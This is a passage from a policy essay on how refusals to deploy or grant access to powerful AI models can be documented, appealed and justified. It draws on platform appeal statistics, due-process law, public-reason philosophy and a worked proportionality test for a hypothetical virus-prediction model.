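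Naming a decision owner makes it harder for a committee to lose track of who decided. It can also produce a scapegoat, especially if the named person is too junior to have had a real choice. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the owner to be senior. They want reviewers to judge her on whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, not on how things turned out. They compare a badly designed review to surgical league tables, which tempt surgeons to turn away the sickest patients to lower their death rates.

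That danger is greater for AI refusals than the paper allows. If the model exposes a patient's records, newspapers will name whoever approved its sale, but if a man dies because nobody traced his implant, his family will probably never learn that a model could have found him. An executive who knows this has a strong incentive to refuse whenever she is in doubt. Reviewing only the decisions that ended in visible harm would strengthen that incentive, so auditors should also examine a random sample of refusals and ask the owner the same questions about each.

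### When the record itself is dangerous

Even a general statement can sometimes give too much away, even if it keeps the model's method secret. If the company announced that the model could identify patients from one brand of hospital software, blackmailers would know which hospitals to attack. A public list of the people who can lift a refusal would also show criminals or governments whom to threaten.

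Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a company withhold such details from the public for a limited time, as with secret government records. That time should depend on when the danger ends. If the software's maker needs ninety days to repair the flaw, the company can name the software on day ninety-one. If the repair takes longer, the company can ask the supervisor for an extension. Until a supervisor is in place, an auditor with no financial interest in the refusal could review extensions, but could only report an unjustified one, not overrule it.

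## How a refusal can be challenged

According to the medical company's one-page record, a rejected hospital can write to the company's access panel. The record doesn't specify who sits on the panel, how soon it must answer or what it can change.

### The parts of a challenge

Parking fines in Amsterdam are a modest example of a decision that people can challenge properly. Cars with cameras read number plates, and a person checks the photographs before the city issues a fine. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how the owner of the parked car then has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows her the photographs. She knows what she supposedly did, what the evidence is, and how long she has to object. She also needs an independent person to decide the appeal, with the power to cancel the fine, and a rule about whether she must pay before the decision.

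A hospital challenging a refusal needs seven things: notice, reasons it can understand, a right to object, an independent decider, a deadline, a remedy, and a rule for what happens until the challenge is decided. Leaving one out can make the others useless. A fair panel can't help a hospital that never hears about the refusal, and a right to object is of little use if the panel can take two years to answer.

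The interim rule, which sets what happens while a challenge is pending, determines which side delay harms. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a customer who disputes a credit card charge needn't pay that amount while the bank investigates, and the bank has at most 90 days to finish. The bank is waiting for its money, so it has a reason to hurry. When a company refuses a hospital access to a model, the delay harms the hospital, and the company has no such reason to hurry.

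Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, use the credit card law as one of their case studies. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out the two questions they use to classify contestation systems. The first is whether the law fixes details such as deadlines in advance or only declares a right to contest and leaves the details to others. The second is whether it provides only a procedure or also grounds on which a challenge can succeed. A developer that only says it welcomes feedback about access has fixed no details and offered no grounds, so it can invent both after reading the complaint. Hospitals would do better with fixed deadlines and a short list of grounds.

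### Decisions by AI and decisions about AI

Kaminski and Urban write mostly about decisions that an AI system makes or helps to make about a person, such as whether she gets a welfare benefit. They argue for an individual right to contest these decisions, modelled on the due process that courts and governments owe people, and would extend it to decisions by private companies. A refusal to deploy is a decision that people make about an AI system, so only some of their argument applies.

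The hospital can get reasons more easily than someone whom an algorithm has turned down. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a description of how such an algorithm works from a justification of its result. The paper draws on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, who discussed a French program that flags families for possible welfare fraud. A family might learn which facts raised its score and still not know why those facts are grounds for suspicion. The hospital mainly needs the justification, and it can ask the executive who withheld the model for one without anyone having to interpret a neural network.

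Evidence is harder to get. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) draws on 168 legal cases to argue that people can't really challenge a decision unless they can see the evidence as well as an explanation. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can't verify the score or test an alternative. A hospital told that the medical model identifies four patients in ten can't check this without running the model, which the company won't allow, so someone else has to run the test on its behalf. British courts handle a similar problem, government reliance on secret evidence, by using special advocates. These are security-cleared lawyers who argue for a person in closed hearings but usually can't discuss the secret evidence with him. An independent tester could examine the model for the hospital and could often tell it more than a special advocate can usually disclose, since only a few details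 are likely to be dangerous.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organisation using an AI system should have to show that its decision was fair. By the same reasoning, the company should have to show how dangerous the model is, because it has the test results, but not how safely the hospital would use the model, because the hospital knows more about its own security.

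Giving notice of a refusal also works differently. A bank that refuses a loan can write to the applicant, but a company that withholds a model from general sale refuses millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the model. The company can only publish its decision, and someone else may have to object on behalf of people like the man with the faulty implant, who doesn't know that the model could help him. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed thought that individual challenges mainly serve individual interests and that groups were better placed to contest a pattern of decisions. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems.

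A patients' group that wants the model on general sale would need a different forum from the twenty-first hospital, which wants only to be on the list. A company's three-person panel can decide whether the hospital meets the company's criteria. But the group's request depends on how much risk to everyone's medical privacy is acceptable, and the panel has no better claim to decide that than the company's executives. The group should therefore be able to take the question to a regulator or the legislature.

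Finally, the hospital has a weaker claim than a person who loses a welfare benefit, because the law entitled that person to the benefit. The company owes the hospital only fair consideration under its published criteria.

### Who has nowhere to go

Developers can often take a government to court, as Anthropic did twice in 2026, winning one case and losing the other. A hospital that a developer turns away usually can't sue the developer, because it has no contract to enforce and the law lets most businesses choose their customers as long as they don't discriminate on a prohibited ground such as race.

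Competition law sometimes limits this freedom, but this doesn't help hospitals much. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said the rival would have to share it only if the refusal would eliminate all competition from the publisher, the network was indispensable, and the rival had no objective justification. A hospital doesn't compete with an AI developer, and the developer would cite safety as its justification. A small security firm that competes with the developer's own security products would have a better chance, but still not a good one.

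An independent researcher who suspects that the medical model is less dangerous than the company claims could expose an unjustified refusal, but the company can refuse her access too, and she has nobody to appeal to. A foreign government has no appeal either. It can ask the developer's home government to intervene, or it can threaten to ban the developer's other products, but the threat is effective only if the country has a large market.

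| Refuser | Objector | Forum | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Developer | Courts, sometimes on narrow grounds | The court sets the order aside or requires a hearing |
| Government | Developer's customer | Courts, if the customer has standing to sue | The same, but often too late |
| Developer | Customer it has cut off | Court or arbitration under the contract | Damages, or occasionally restored access |
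| Developer | Hospital or researcher it never admitted | Usually none outside the company | Whatever the company offers |
| Developer | Foreign government | Diplomacy | Negotiated access |
| Public agency that declines to adopt | People it serves | Ombudsman or elected representatives; courts if the agency has broken a legal duty | A new decision, but rarely an order to adopt the system |
| Certification body | Developer | The body's appeal procedure | A new assessment |
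| State that blocks a treaty | Other states | None | A treaty negotiated elsewhere |

Legislators could create a forum where people a developer excludes can contest the decision. The EU did something similar for social media users, who also had few realistic ways to challenge a company's decision. Under its Digital Services Act, when a large platform removes a user's post, the user can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to a certified outside body.

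### Do appeals work?

Platforms reverse their decisions fairly often when users complain. According to European Commission figures reported in eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, users contested 165 million decisions inside the platforms, which reversed about 30% of them and rejected the other complaints, about 115 million. Outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases in the same period, a tiny fraction of the complaints rejected, and overturned the platform in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

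The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe is one of those bodies. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) covers its first ten months, when it made over 1,500 decisions and overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of them. That figure exaggerates how often the platforms had misjudged a post. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, about two-thirds of the reversals were default decisions, and Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* explains that the Centre often ruled for the user when the platform supplied no details. Defaults therefore made up about half of all its decisions. If the Centre saw the content in every case it decided for the platform, it disagreed with the platform in about half of the cases where it could review the content.

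Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that, in the year to March 2026, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases where it could review the content. For cases about removed content, the figure was 52%. But the Centre could review the content in just under 3,000 of its more than 10,000 decisions, RTÉ reports.

These bodies handle much less dangerous things than AI models that find software flaws. British asylum appeals may be a better comparison because mistakes there can be fatal. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* reports that 39.5% of the 14,117 appeals that judges decided in 2025 succeeded. Many others never reached a judge because the Home Office withdrew its refusal first.

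| Reviewer | Cases | Share that went against the original decision |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms reviewing themselves | 165 million | About 30% |
| EU out-of-court bodies | Over 1,800 | 52% of those resolved |
| Appeals Centre Europe, first ten months | Over 1,500 | Over 75%, mostly by default |
| Appeals Centre Europe, year to March 2026, where it saw the content | Nearly 3,000 | 59% |
| UK judges in asylum appeals, 2025 | 14,117 | 39.5% |

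These numbers show that outsiders who review a refusal frequently disagree with it, even after the original decider has had a chance to reconsider. They don't measure how many refusals were mistaken overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and the reviewers themselves could be wrong. AI developers make far fewer access decisions than social media platforms and can spend longer on each, but it would still be surprising if outsiders almost never disagreed with them.

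An appeals system can fail because the reviewer doesn't get the evidence. YouTube sent the Centre no content in its first ten months, according to Dawn, and the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. Ruling for the user by default when evidence is missing makes sense if the worst result is that an offensive post returns. But a developer that misses a deadline shouldn't have to hand over a model that can hack into hospitals. It would be safer to fine the developer or announce publicly that it didn't answer.

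Delay is the other problem. The number of pending UK asylum appeals almost doubled in 2025, from 41,987 to 80,333, while only 26,067 were closed for any reason. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about three years even if nobody filed a new appeal, and most AI models would be obsolete by then. By contrast, Appeals Centre Europe reduced its average handling time to a few weeks, well within the legal limit of 90 days.

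An appeal doesn't necessarily make a decision seem fairer to people. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran an online experiment in which participants responded to an unfavourable decision about social media content. Some could not appeal, and the others were given different designs of appeal. None of the designs improved participants' ratings of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or of how much control they felt they had. But *AppealMod* (2023) points out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that no appeal could change the outcome. The experiment is therefore good evidence that appeals that always fail don't improve people's view of a decision, but weak evidence about appeals that sometimes succeed.

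Satisfaction is a poor measure of an appeals system. In *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that news feed controls made users more satisfied even when the controls did nothing. A developer could presumably satisfy rejected hospitals with a sympathetically worded appeal form that nobody reads. A better measure is whether the panel corrects mistakes the company would otherwise have let stand.

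Schmude and colleagues interviewed one expert who feared that requests would overwhelm an institution with a good procedure. *AppealMod* tested a remedy for four months in a Reddit community of over 29 million users. Users who appealed had to provide more information before a moderator read their appeals. Moderators then saw only 30% of the initial appeals but granted about as many as in a control group, so most people who gave up probably had weak cases. A hospital can presumably manage a two-page form, though a small clinic may need help from its professional association.

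### A hospital network asks for access

Suppose a developer limits a powerful security model to forty organisations whose software many others depend on. A network of nine hospitals applies, and the developer rejects it for being only a user of software. The network objects on three grounds:

1. **The developer got a fact wrong.** The network's engineers maintain a free program for exchanging X-rays, which 310 other hospitals use.
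2. **It applied its criteria inconsistently.** It admitted a chain of private clinics that maintains no software.
3. **It could reduce the danger without a complete refusal.** It could search the X-ray program for flaws itself and send the network only the results.

The network might also think that the developer should sell the model to everyone, but this panel couldn't rule on that. Its three members are a security engineer, a hospital administrator from outside the programme, and a retired judge. An independent body appoints them and pays them from a fee that the developer can't withdraw.

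| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer sends its refusal, the criterion it applied and instructions for objecting |
| By day 14 | The network files its grounds and evidence |
| By day 21 | The developer replies, and shows an independent tester anything too dangerous to show the network |
| By day 35 | The panel hears both sides and decides |
| By day 42 | The developer carries out the decision or publishes its reasons for not doing so |

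Open-weight models may trail the best closed ones by only six months, so 42 days is almost a quarter of the period when access is especially valuable. A 90-day limit like the EU's would take up half of it. If intruders were already inside the network, the panel's chair could ask the developer to search the program within 48 hours.

The panel accepts the first ground. It rejects the second because the clinic chain turns out to run a region's emergency telephone system, which the developer's published criteria also covered. The panel would normally recommend access for two named engineers on the developer's servers, but the tester confirms that criminals stole an engineer's password last year and that the network hasn't fixed the weakness. The panel therefore chooses the third option, in which the developer searches the X-ray program and sends the results. This makes the program safer for 310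 hospitals, although the network doesn't get what it asked for. The network can apply again once it has repaired its security.

The panel's decision should bind the developer only in part. Under the Digital Services Act, the outside bodies can't impose a binding settlement, so a platform that loses can ignore the result. The developer should instead agree in advance to accept the panel's findings on the facts and on whether the developer followed its own criteria. It loses little by doing so, since it chose the criteria. But it should keep the final say on whether giving a particular applicant the model is too dangerous, because three part-time panellists shouldn't be able to force a company to supply something it reasonably believes will cause serious harm. If the developer overrides the panel, it should have to explain why in public.

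Funding can make a panel less independent even if no one tells it what to decide. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* notes that Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. The Centre still often rules against platforms, so the connection hasn't made it reluctant to do so. But a developer that could end its panel's funding after a decision it disliked would have much more influence over the panel than a founding grant gives.

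### Refusing first and confirming later

A refusal can take effect at once and remain in force while a panel or court considers an appeal. This answers the most serious objection to appeals, that they delay urgent protection, and it should be the normal rule for a model that a company has never released.

A regulator whose ban is already in force can delay as long as it likes. A provisional refusal avoids this by lapsing on a fixed date unless someone confirms it. For example, when a US federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason or the other side agrees to a longer period.

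US copyright law has a weaker version, which Kaminski and Urban also study. A website that receives a copyright complaint normally removes the material promptly. If the person who posted it objects, the website puts it back after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. No independent reviewer has to find the complaint convincing, so a rich complainant can keep the material offline just by filing a lawsuit. A ban on an AI model needs a stricter test, in which someone other than the official who imposed the ban examines the evidence.

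A simple calculation shows when stopping first makes sense. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, h the harm it would do each day if it were, and b the benefit the model provides each day. The regulator should stop the model if

p × h > b.

Suppose the medical model does $400,000 of good a day, and a newly discovered trick for extracting patients' names would do $3 million of harm a day if it worked reliably. If the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that it does, the expected harm is $600,000 a day, so the regulator should stop the model immediately. Two weeks later, tests cut the chance to 10%. The expected harm is now $300,000 a day, so the regulator should allow the model back. The two-week suspension has cost $5.6 million in lost benefits. A six-month ban with no required review would have cost about $72 million.

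The length of the ban doesn't affect whether the regulator should impose it, but it determines how much harm a false alarm causes. The deadline should therefore depend mostly on how long it takes to get better evidence. If a proper test takes five weeks, a two-week limit would force the regulator to guess twice. The regulator could be allowed one extension if it shows that the test has started. A 14-day limit would have required someone to examine the evidence only once during the Fable 5 order, which lasted 18 days.

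Provisional refusals have weaknesses. Confirmation can become a routine signature, as the annual renewals of secret patents probably have. An official could also let a ban lapse and then issue an identical one, so the law should forbid a second ban on the same evidence. An official who forgets the deadline might let a dangerous model return. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the official can stop it again within hours, so people will be exposed only for that time. A ban on publishing a model's weights, however, should continue until the reviewer has decided, and the deadline should apply to the reviewer instead of the official.

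## What counts as a good enough reason

A court or panel that hears a challenge to a refusal has to decide whether the refuser's reasons are good enough. A company could accurately record either "the model is dangerous" or "we didn't like the customer" as its reason and defend it at a hearing. To judge whether a reason is good enough, the reviewer needs a standard beyond her own opinion of the model.

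### Rawls and Binns on public reason

The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in a free society would always disagree about religion and morality, even if they were all reasonable. They still have to live under the same laws. He argued that when citizens use the state's power over one another on the most basic political questions, they should give reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He called this public reason. For example, a legislator can defend banning a drug by pointing to the deaths it causes, which believers and atheists both care about, but not by saying that his church forbids it.

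*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) applies this idea to organisations that make decisions by algorithm. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application. The bank says the program predicts defaults well, and the applicant replies that she doesn't trust machine learning. If the bank's standards always decide the matter, its explanation is a formality, but if the applicant's always do, she can block even an accurate and fair program. Binns therefore wants the bank to justify the program by standards of evidence and fairness that all reasonable people could accept.

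The need for a public reason also limits what people can complain about. Binns imagines a tenant whose religion helped him get housing until a rental agency removed that bias from its scoring program. He can't give a public reason for wanting his advantage back. A hospital that had access to the medical model only because its director knew the founder can't give a public reason for wanting its access back either.

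Public reason matters most when someone decides for everyone. If the medical company's founder believes that machines should never read about the sick, he can refuse, as a matter of conscience, to sell the model. A health minister with the same belief could not use it to justify banning the model in every hospital.

Rawls allowed people to rely on scientific findings only when these were not controversial. This standard fits AI poorly because many refusals depend on forecasts that experts dispute, and a government that waited for the experts to agree might act too late. It seems more reasonable to let a government act on a disputed forecast if it publishes the evidence and the refusal would also make sense to people with somewhat different forecasts.

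### What Lazar thinks the powerful owe

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who govern others through computing systems owe them explanations. These must show that they use their power for good ends, use it properly, and have the right to use it. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they meet the last two conditions. In one of Lazar's examples, a town's computer secretly picks 100 litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. If one of them orders a woman to pick up some rubbish, she can't tell whether he is a real constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority.

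Lazar distinguishes explaining a decision from merely justifying it. The medical company's refusal might be justified because the model exposes patients, even though the company actually refused because it was short of computing power. The justification shows that the refusal was acceptable, but the hospitals need the explanation to predict what will happen when the company buys more computers.

An explanation should also show whether a small change would have reversed the decision. If the company's limit is one patient in ten and the model identified 11 patients from 100 records, a single match made the difference, and the hospitals should know that.

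One objection is that people care more about whether a decision is good than whether it is explained. Most patients, for example, would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that patients can safely choose this way because trials have tested the treatment, they have good reason to trust their doctors, and their doctors want them to recover. These conditions seldom hold when a company refuses to deploy AI. Nobody runs a trial of withholding a model, and the company may profit from withholding it.

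Lazar thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on the public record, so that people can object to them, than that everyone can accept them. A reviewer can apply this standard more easily than Binns's, because she doesn't have to work out what all reasonable people could accept. But publication isn't enough, because a company can publish a bad reason.

Publication can even help a bad decision win acceptance. Abiri describes research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that respondents considered policies more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship that no independent court could review. Fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect. Abiri, who studies legitimacy as public acceptance, warns that organisations can use rulebooks and review boards for show. He recommends making rules in institutions that people already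 recognise, explaining them in familiar forms and giving people a real chance to have decisions reconsidered. A hospital may well find a short safety notice, like those that drug regulators send out, easier to use than a 200-page technical report, but the familiar format doesn't make the reasons in it any stronger.

### Rationing treatment and restricting a capability

Health services have long had to explain why they refuse people things that would help them. The best-known framework for doing this fairly comes from the ethicist Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who published an update of it in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2008). It assumes that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on the principles for sharing out care, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of English health commissioners, explains. *Priority setting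 in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the four conditions:

- **Relevance:** the decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant.
- **Publicity:** anyone can find out what the decision was and the reasons for it.
- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge the decision, and the decider can change it in response.
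- **Enforcement:** either the institution itself or a public regulator makes sure that it meets the other three conditions.

An insurer that won't pay for an expensive cancer drug has much in common with a company that withholds a useful model. Neither denies that what it withholds is valuable. *Who decides who goes first?* observes that any allocation of health care benefits some people and not others. Daniels and Sabin's framework also suits companies better than one might expect, because they developed it for US health maintenance organisations, which provide care to people who enrol with them, according to *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting*.

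The main difference is scarcity. Daniels and Sabin define relevant reasons as those that bear on caring for patients "under necessary resource constraints". When a hospital gives its last intensive care bed to one patient, another goes without. But the other twenty hospitals don't get any more of the model when the medical company turns away the twenty-first, so the company can't justify its refusal by saying that somebody else needed it more. It has to show that giving this hospital access would harm someone, unless it is short of computing power, in which case it is rationing in the ordinary sense.

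The members of a health plan also share a budget, so each gains something from limits on the others. A hospital in Peru that is denied a model to protect patients in Norway may get nothing in return. An insurer can usually publish all its reasoning, since a calculation of what a drug costs can't be used to hurt patients. Appeals and enforcement carry over to AI fairly well, but relevance needs a new definition based on preventing harm, and publicity needs an exception for dangerous details.

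### Does a private company owe anyone reasons?

A bakery that stops selling rye bread doesn't have to explain itself, and an AI company could claim the same freedom. Lazar accepts that some power needs almost no justification. If Ben loves Anna and she doesn't love him, she has power over his happiness, but whom she loves is her own business. A duty to explain could also backfire, because a company that had to defend every model it withheld might stop telling anyone what it had built.

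The usual reply is that a company's duty grows as people come to depend on the capability, as substitutes become harder to find, and as the refusal affects more people who never dealt with the company. Lazar's argument that a company's customers can't consent on behalf of outsiders who are made worse off supports the last point. Binns accepts that governments may face stricter standards than companies, but notes that companies often have to justify themselves too.

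This is hard to turn into a precise rule. A lack of substitutes matters only if people need the capability. If the only model that writes sea shanties disappeared, for example, it wouldn't do much harm. One possible rule is that a company must publish its reasons if people could suffer serious harm without the capability and no comparable product will be available within 90 days. The medical company would then have to publish, because it expects about 300 patients to go untraced and a rival to take nine months to offer a comparable product.

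The rule is difficult to apply to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's reportedly similar GPT-5.6 reached selected customers within the 90 days, but the general public only two days after that period ended. Whether Anthropic owed anyone reasons would depend on which launch counted, and in April nobody knew either date. The rule would therefore have to rely on a forecast, but the developer is often best placed to make it and could avoid the duty by predicting that a rival was close. Outsiders also struggle to say how much they need a model they have never used.

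A rough threshold is good enough for a duty to explain, because if a reviewer sets it slightly too low, a company only has to write a page that it arguably didn't owe. The same threshold would be far too crude for deciding whether a company must sell a dangerous model, so the argument from dependence supports a duty to give reasons much more strongly than a duty to supply. The duty could begin when testers find the capability, to avoid rewarding companies that keep quiet. The company could first give its reasons to a regulator in confidence.

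### A proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a test called proportionality to judge laws that limit people's rights. A reviewer could adapt it to AI refusals by asking four questions in order:

1. Does the refusal have a legitimate aim?
2. Is there evidence that refusing serves that aim?
3. Would something less restrictive achieve it?
4. Do the benefits of refusing fairly outweigh the losses?

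The third question is similar to part of Lazar's account of legitimate power. He thinks the powerful should use no more power than their objective requires.

Suppose a company has built a model that predicts how viruses will change. Vaccine researchers could use it to save lives, but someone might also use it to make a virus more dangerous. The company refuses to give outsiders access. A rival will offer something similar in a year, so the reviewer considers only that year. The numbers that follow are invented.

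The company's aim is to prevent a man-made epidemic, which almost anyone would accept as legitimate. If its aim were to delay vaccine makers that compete with its own drug business, its refusal would fail on this point.

**The evidence.** In the company's tests, biologists planned dangerous work much more successfully with the model than with existing tools. The company estimates that selling the model to everyone would add a 1 in 5,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people, or 2,000 expected deaths. If people could already download an equally capable model, refusing would prevent hardly any of these deaths, so the refusal would probably fail at this step.

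**Less restrictive means.** The company could let 400 vetted laboratories use the model on its servers and monitor what they do. This would cut the chance of an epidemic to 1 in 50,000, or 200 expected deaths. It would also save 600 lives through better vaccines, compared with 800 under general sale. German courts reject a measure at this step only if the alternative would work equally well. Vetted access is slightly more dangerous than no access, so under the German approach the company's refusal passes this step and goes on to the last one.

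Complete refusal is not justified, because compared with vetted access it prevents 200 expected deaths but forgoes saving 600 lives. Refusing general sale while supplying the laboratories prevents 1,800 expected deaths compared with general sale and forgoes saving 200 lives, so the company can justify that policy.

Some people would object to treating a small chance of a catastrophe as equal to a smaller but certain loss, because a society might never recover from an epidemic that killed 10 million. The reviewer can account for this by giving epidemic deaths more weight, but complete refusal would be the better choice only if she counted each one as more than three times as bad as a death from ordinary disease.

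### How the burden of proof changes the answer

Nobody could know that the chance of an epidemic was 1 in 5,000. Suppose experts' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, but they agree that vetting would remove nine-tenths of the risk. The table shows expected lives saved minus expected deaths.

| Chance of an epidemic under general sale | General sale | Vetted laboratories only | Complete refusal | Best choice |
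|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | +700 | +590 | 0 | General sale |
| 1 in 5,000 | −1,200 | +400 | 0 | Vetted laboratories |
| 1 in 1,000 | −9,200 | −400 | 0 | Complete refusal |

The same evidence leads to opposite results depending on who has to prove their case. The company must sell the model to everyone if it has to prove that refusing is right even on the lowest estimate of the risk, while the laboratories get no access if they have to prove that access is safe even on the highest.

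The calculation also shows that people with very different views of the danger could all accept vetted access. If p is the chance of an epidemic under general sale, general sale is worth 800 − 10,000,000p lives, and vetted access is worth 600 − 1,000,000p. Vetted access is therefore best whenever p lies between about 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 1,700. Such agreement is close to what Rawls hoped public reasons would achieve.

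Canada's version of the proportionality test comes from a case about the burden of proof, *R v Oakes* (1986). A law presumed that anyone caught with illegal drugs intended to sell them unless they proved otherwise. The Supreme Court struck down the law and held that a government must justify limiting a right. For the same reason, a government that forbids others to deploy an AI model should normally carry the burden of proof. Someone who wants to publish a model's weights should carry it too, because nobody can undo the publication. A company that only refuses to sell its own model should at least have to produce its test results.

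But whoever carries the burden of proof shouldn't have to satisfy the most extreme expert, because either side can nearly always find someone with a more alarming or more reassuring estimate. If the reviewer gives the three estimates in the table equal weight, the average risk is about 1 in 2,500, and vetted access is still the best choice. The burden of proof is most useful for deciding who has to gather better evidence and who loses if nobody does.

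### Commercial interest, rivalry and retaliation

A proportionality test works only if the refuser gives its real reasons. The reviewer should count some motives in the refuser's favour, treat others as a reason to examine the evidence more closely, and ignore the rest.

| Can justify a refusal | Need disclosure | Cannot justify a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, supported by evidence | Profit | Retaliation against a critic |
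| A model too unreliable for the use | Rivalry with another company or country | Favouritism towards friends or allies |
| Conscience, for the refuser's own conduct | Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity | Hiding an embarrassing test result |

A company can decline to sell a model simply because selling it would lose money, provided nobody depends on it. If people do depend on it, the company has to disclose its commercial interest so they know how carefully to check its safety claims.

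Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with. An American official might tell American voters that a Chinese hospital can't have a model because the United States needs to stay ahead. The hospital could understand that reason but would have no cause to accept it. If the official instead said that the Chinese government might force the hospital to hand over the model, the hospital could at least dispute the claim. Rawls's idea of public reason is of limited help here because he developed it for citizens of one country.

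People who decide whether to refuse access often have mixed motives. Suppose a hospital's director criticises the medical company, and a week later the company cuts the hospital off, citing its weak passwords. The reviewer should find out whether the company also cut off other hospitals with equally weak passwords. If it didn't, it was probably retaliating. But the passwords are still weak, so she shouldn't restore access immediately. She should require the company to apply the same password rule to every hospital and to restore this hospital's access once it has fixed its passwords.

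### Keeping the dangerous part secret

The virus company can't publish everything it knows, but it can publish enough for others to judge its reasons. It might say that it gave 40 biologists a planning task, and that 14 of the 20 who used the model succeeded, compared with 5 of the 20 who used existing tools. A reader could then ask whether 40 people were enough and whether the task resembled a real attack, without knowing which virus the task involved.

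In general, a company should publish what helps people judge a result and withhold what helps them repeat it. If a fact would help with both, an independent expert should see it and state publicly whether it supports the company's conclusion. For example, the name of the virus might help people repeat the result but also show that the task was unrealistically easy.

Lazar makes a similar proposal for governments. A military can't explain its use of AI to its enemies, but it can do so in a secure setting to the representatives voters have chosen to oversee it. He thinks this satisfies the military's duty to explain because it owes the explanation to the political community and not to its targets. An expert hired by a company represents nobody, however careful she is, so it would be better for a legislature or regulator to choose her. Even then, people in other countries would have to trust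 someone they had no part in choosing.

### Can a reviewer grade legitimacy?

A reviewer might hope to use the grading scale Rost published in 2026 instead. It covers six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or stop an AI system), non-domination (whether people can contest decisions that affect them), subsidiarity (whether decisions happen at the lowest level that works) and institutional resilience. Each dimension gets one of four grades. "Strong" means working institutions meet the requirements, "adequate" means there are minor gaps, "strained" means there are weaknesses only reform can fix, and "failing" means nothing in place meets the core requirements.

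| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| US courts' use of sentencing software | Strained | Strained |
| FDA rules for medical devices | Adequate | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing |

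Rost is unusually open about the method behind his scale. He lists the evidence for each grade, identifies the grades he considers borderline and works through one example in full, so a critic can dispute a particular judgement instead of the whole table. But he says other people still need to test his grades, and that he can't tell whether the companies do badly because their models are so capable or because their commitments are new and voluntary.

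The larger problem for judging refusals is how he defines legitimacy. He asks whether an arrangement offers justifications that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. But the indicators he grades by depend heavily on democratic authorisation, and an arrangement "fails" if private actors exercise something like government power without it. A company that published excellent reasons for withholding a model could therefore get the same grade as one that published none. OpenAI would presumably have failed whether it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or released it, so the grade couldn't have helped anyone decide which to do.

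This happens because the scale combines who has the right to decide with how good the reasons are. A reviewer could grade these separately. She might give the virus company a low grade for authority, since nobody elected it, and a high one for its reasons if it supplies the vetted laboratories and publishes its test. Rost's accountability dimension needs less change because it follows Bovens's account, and a reviewer can check each part of that account for a single refusal.
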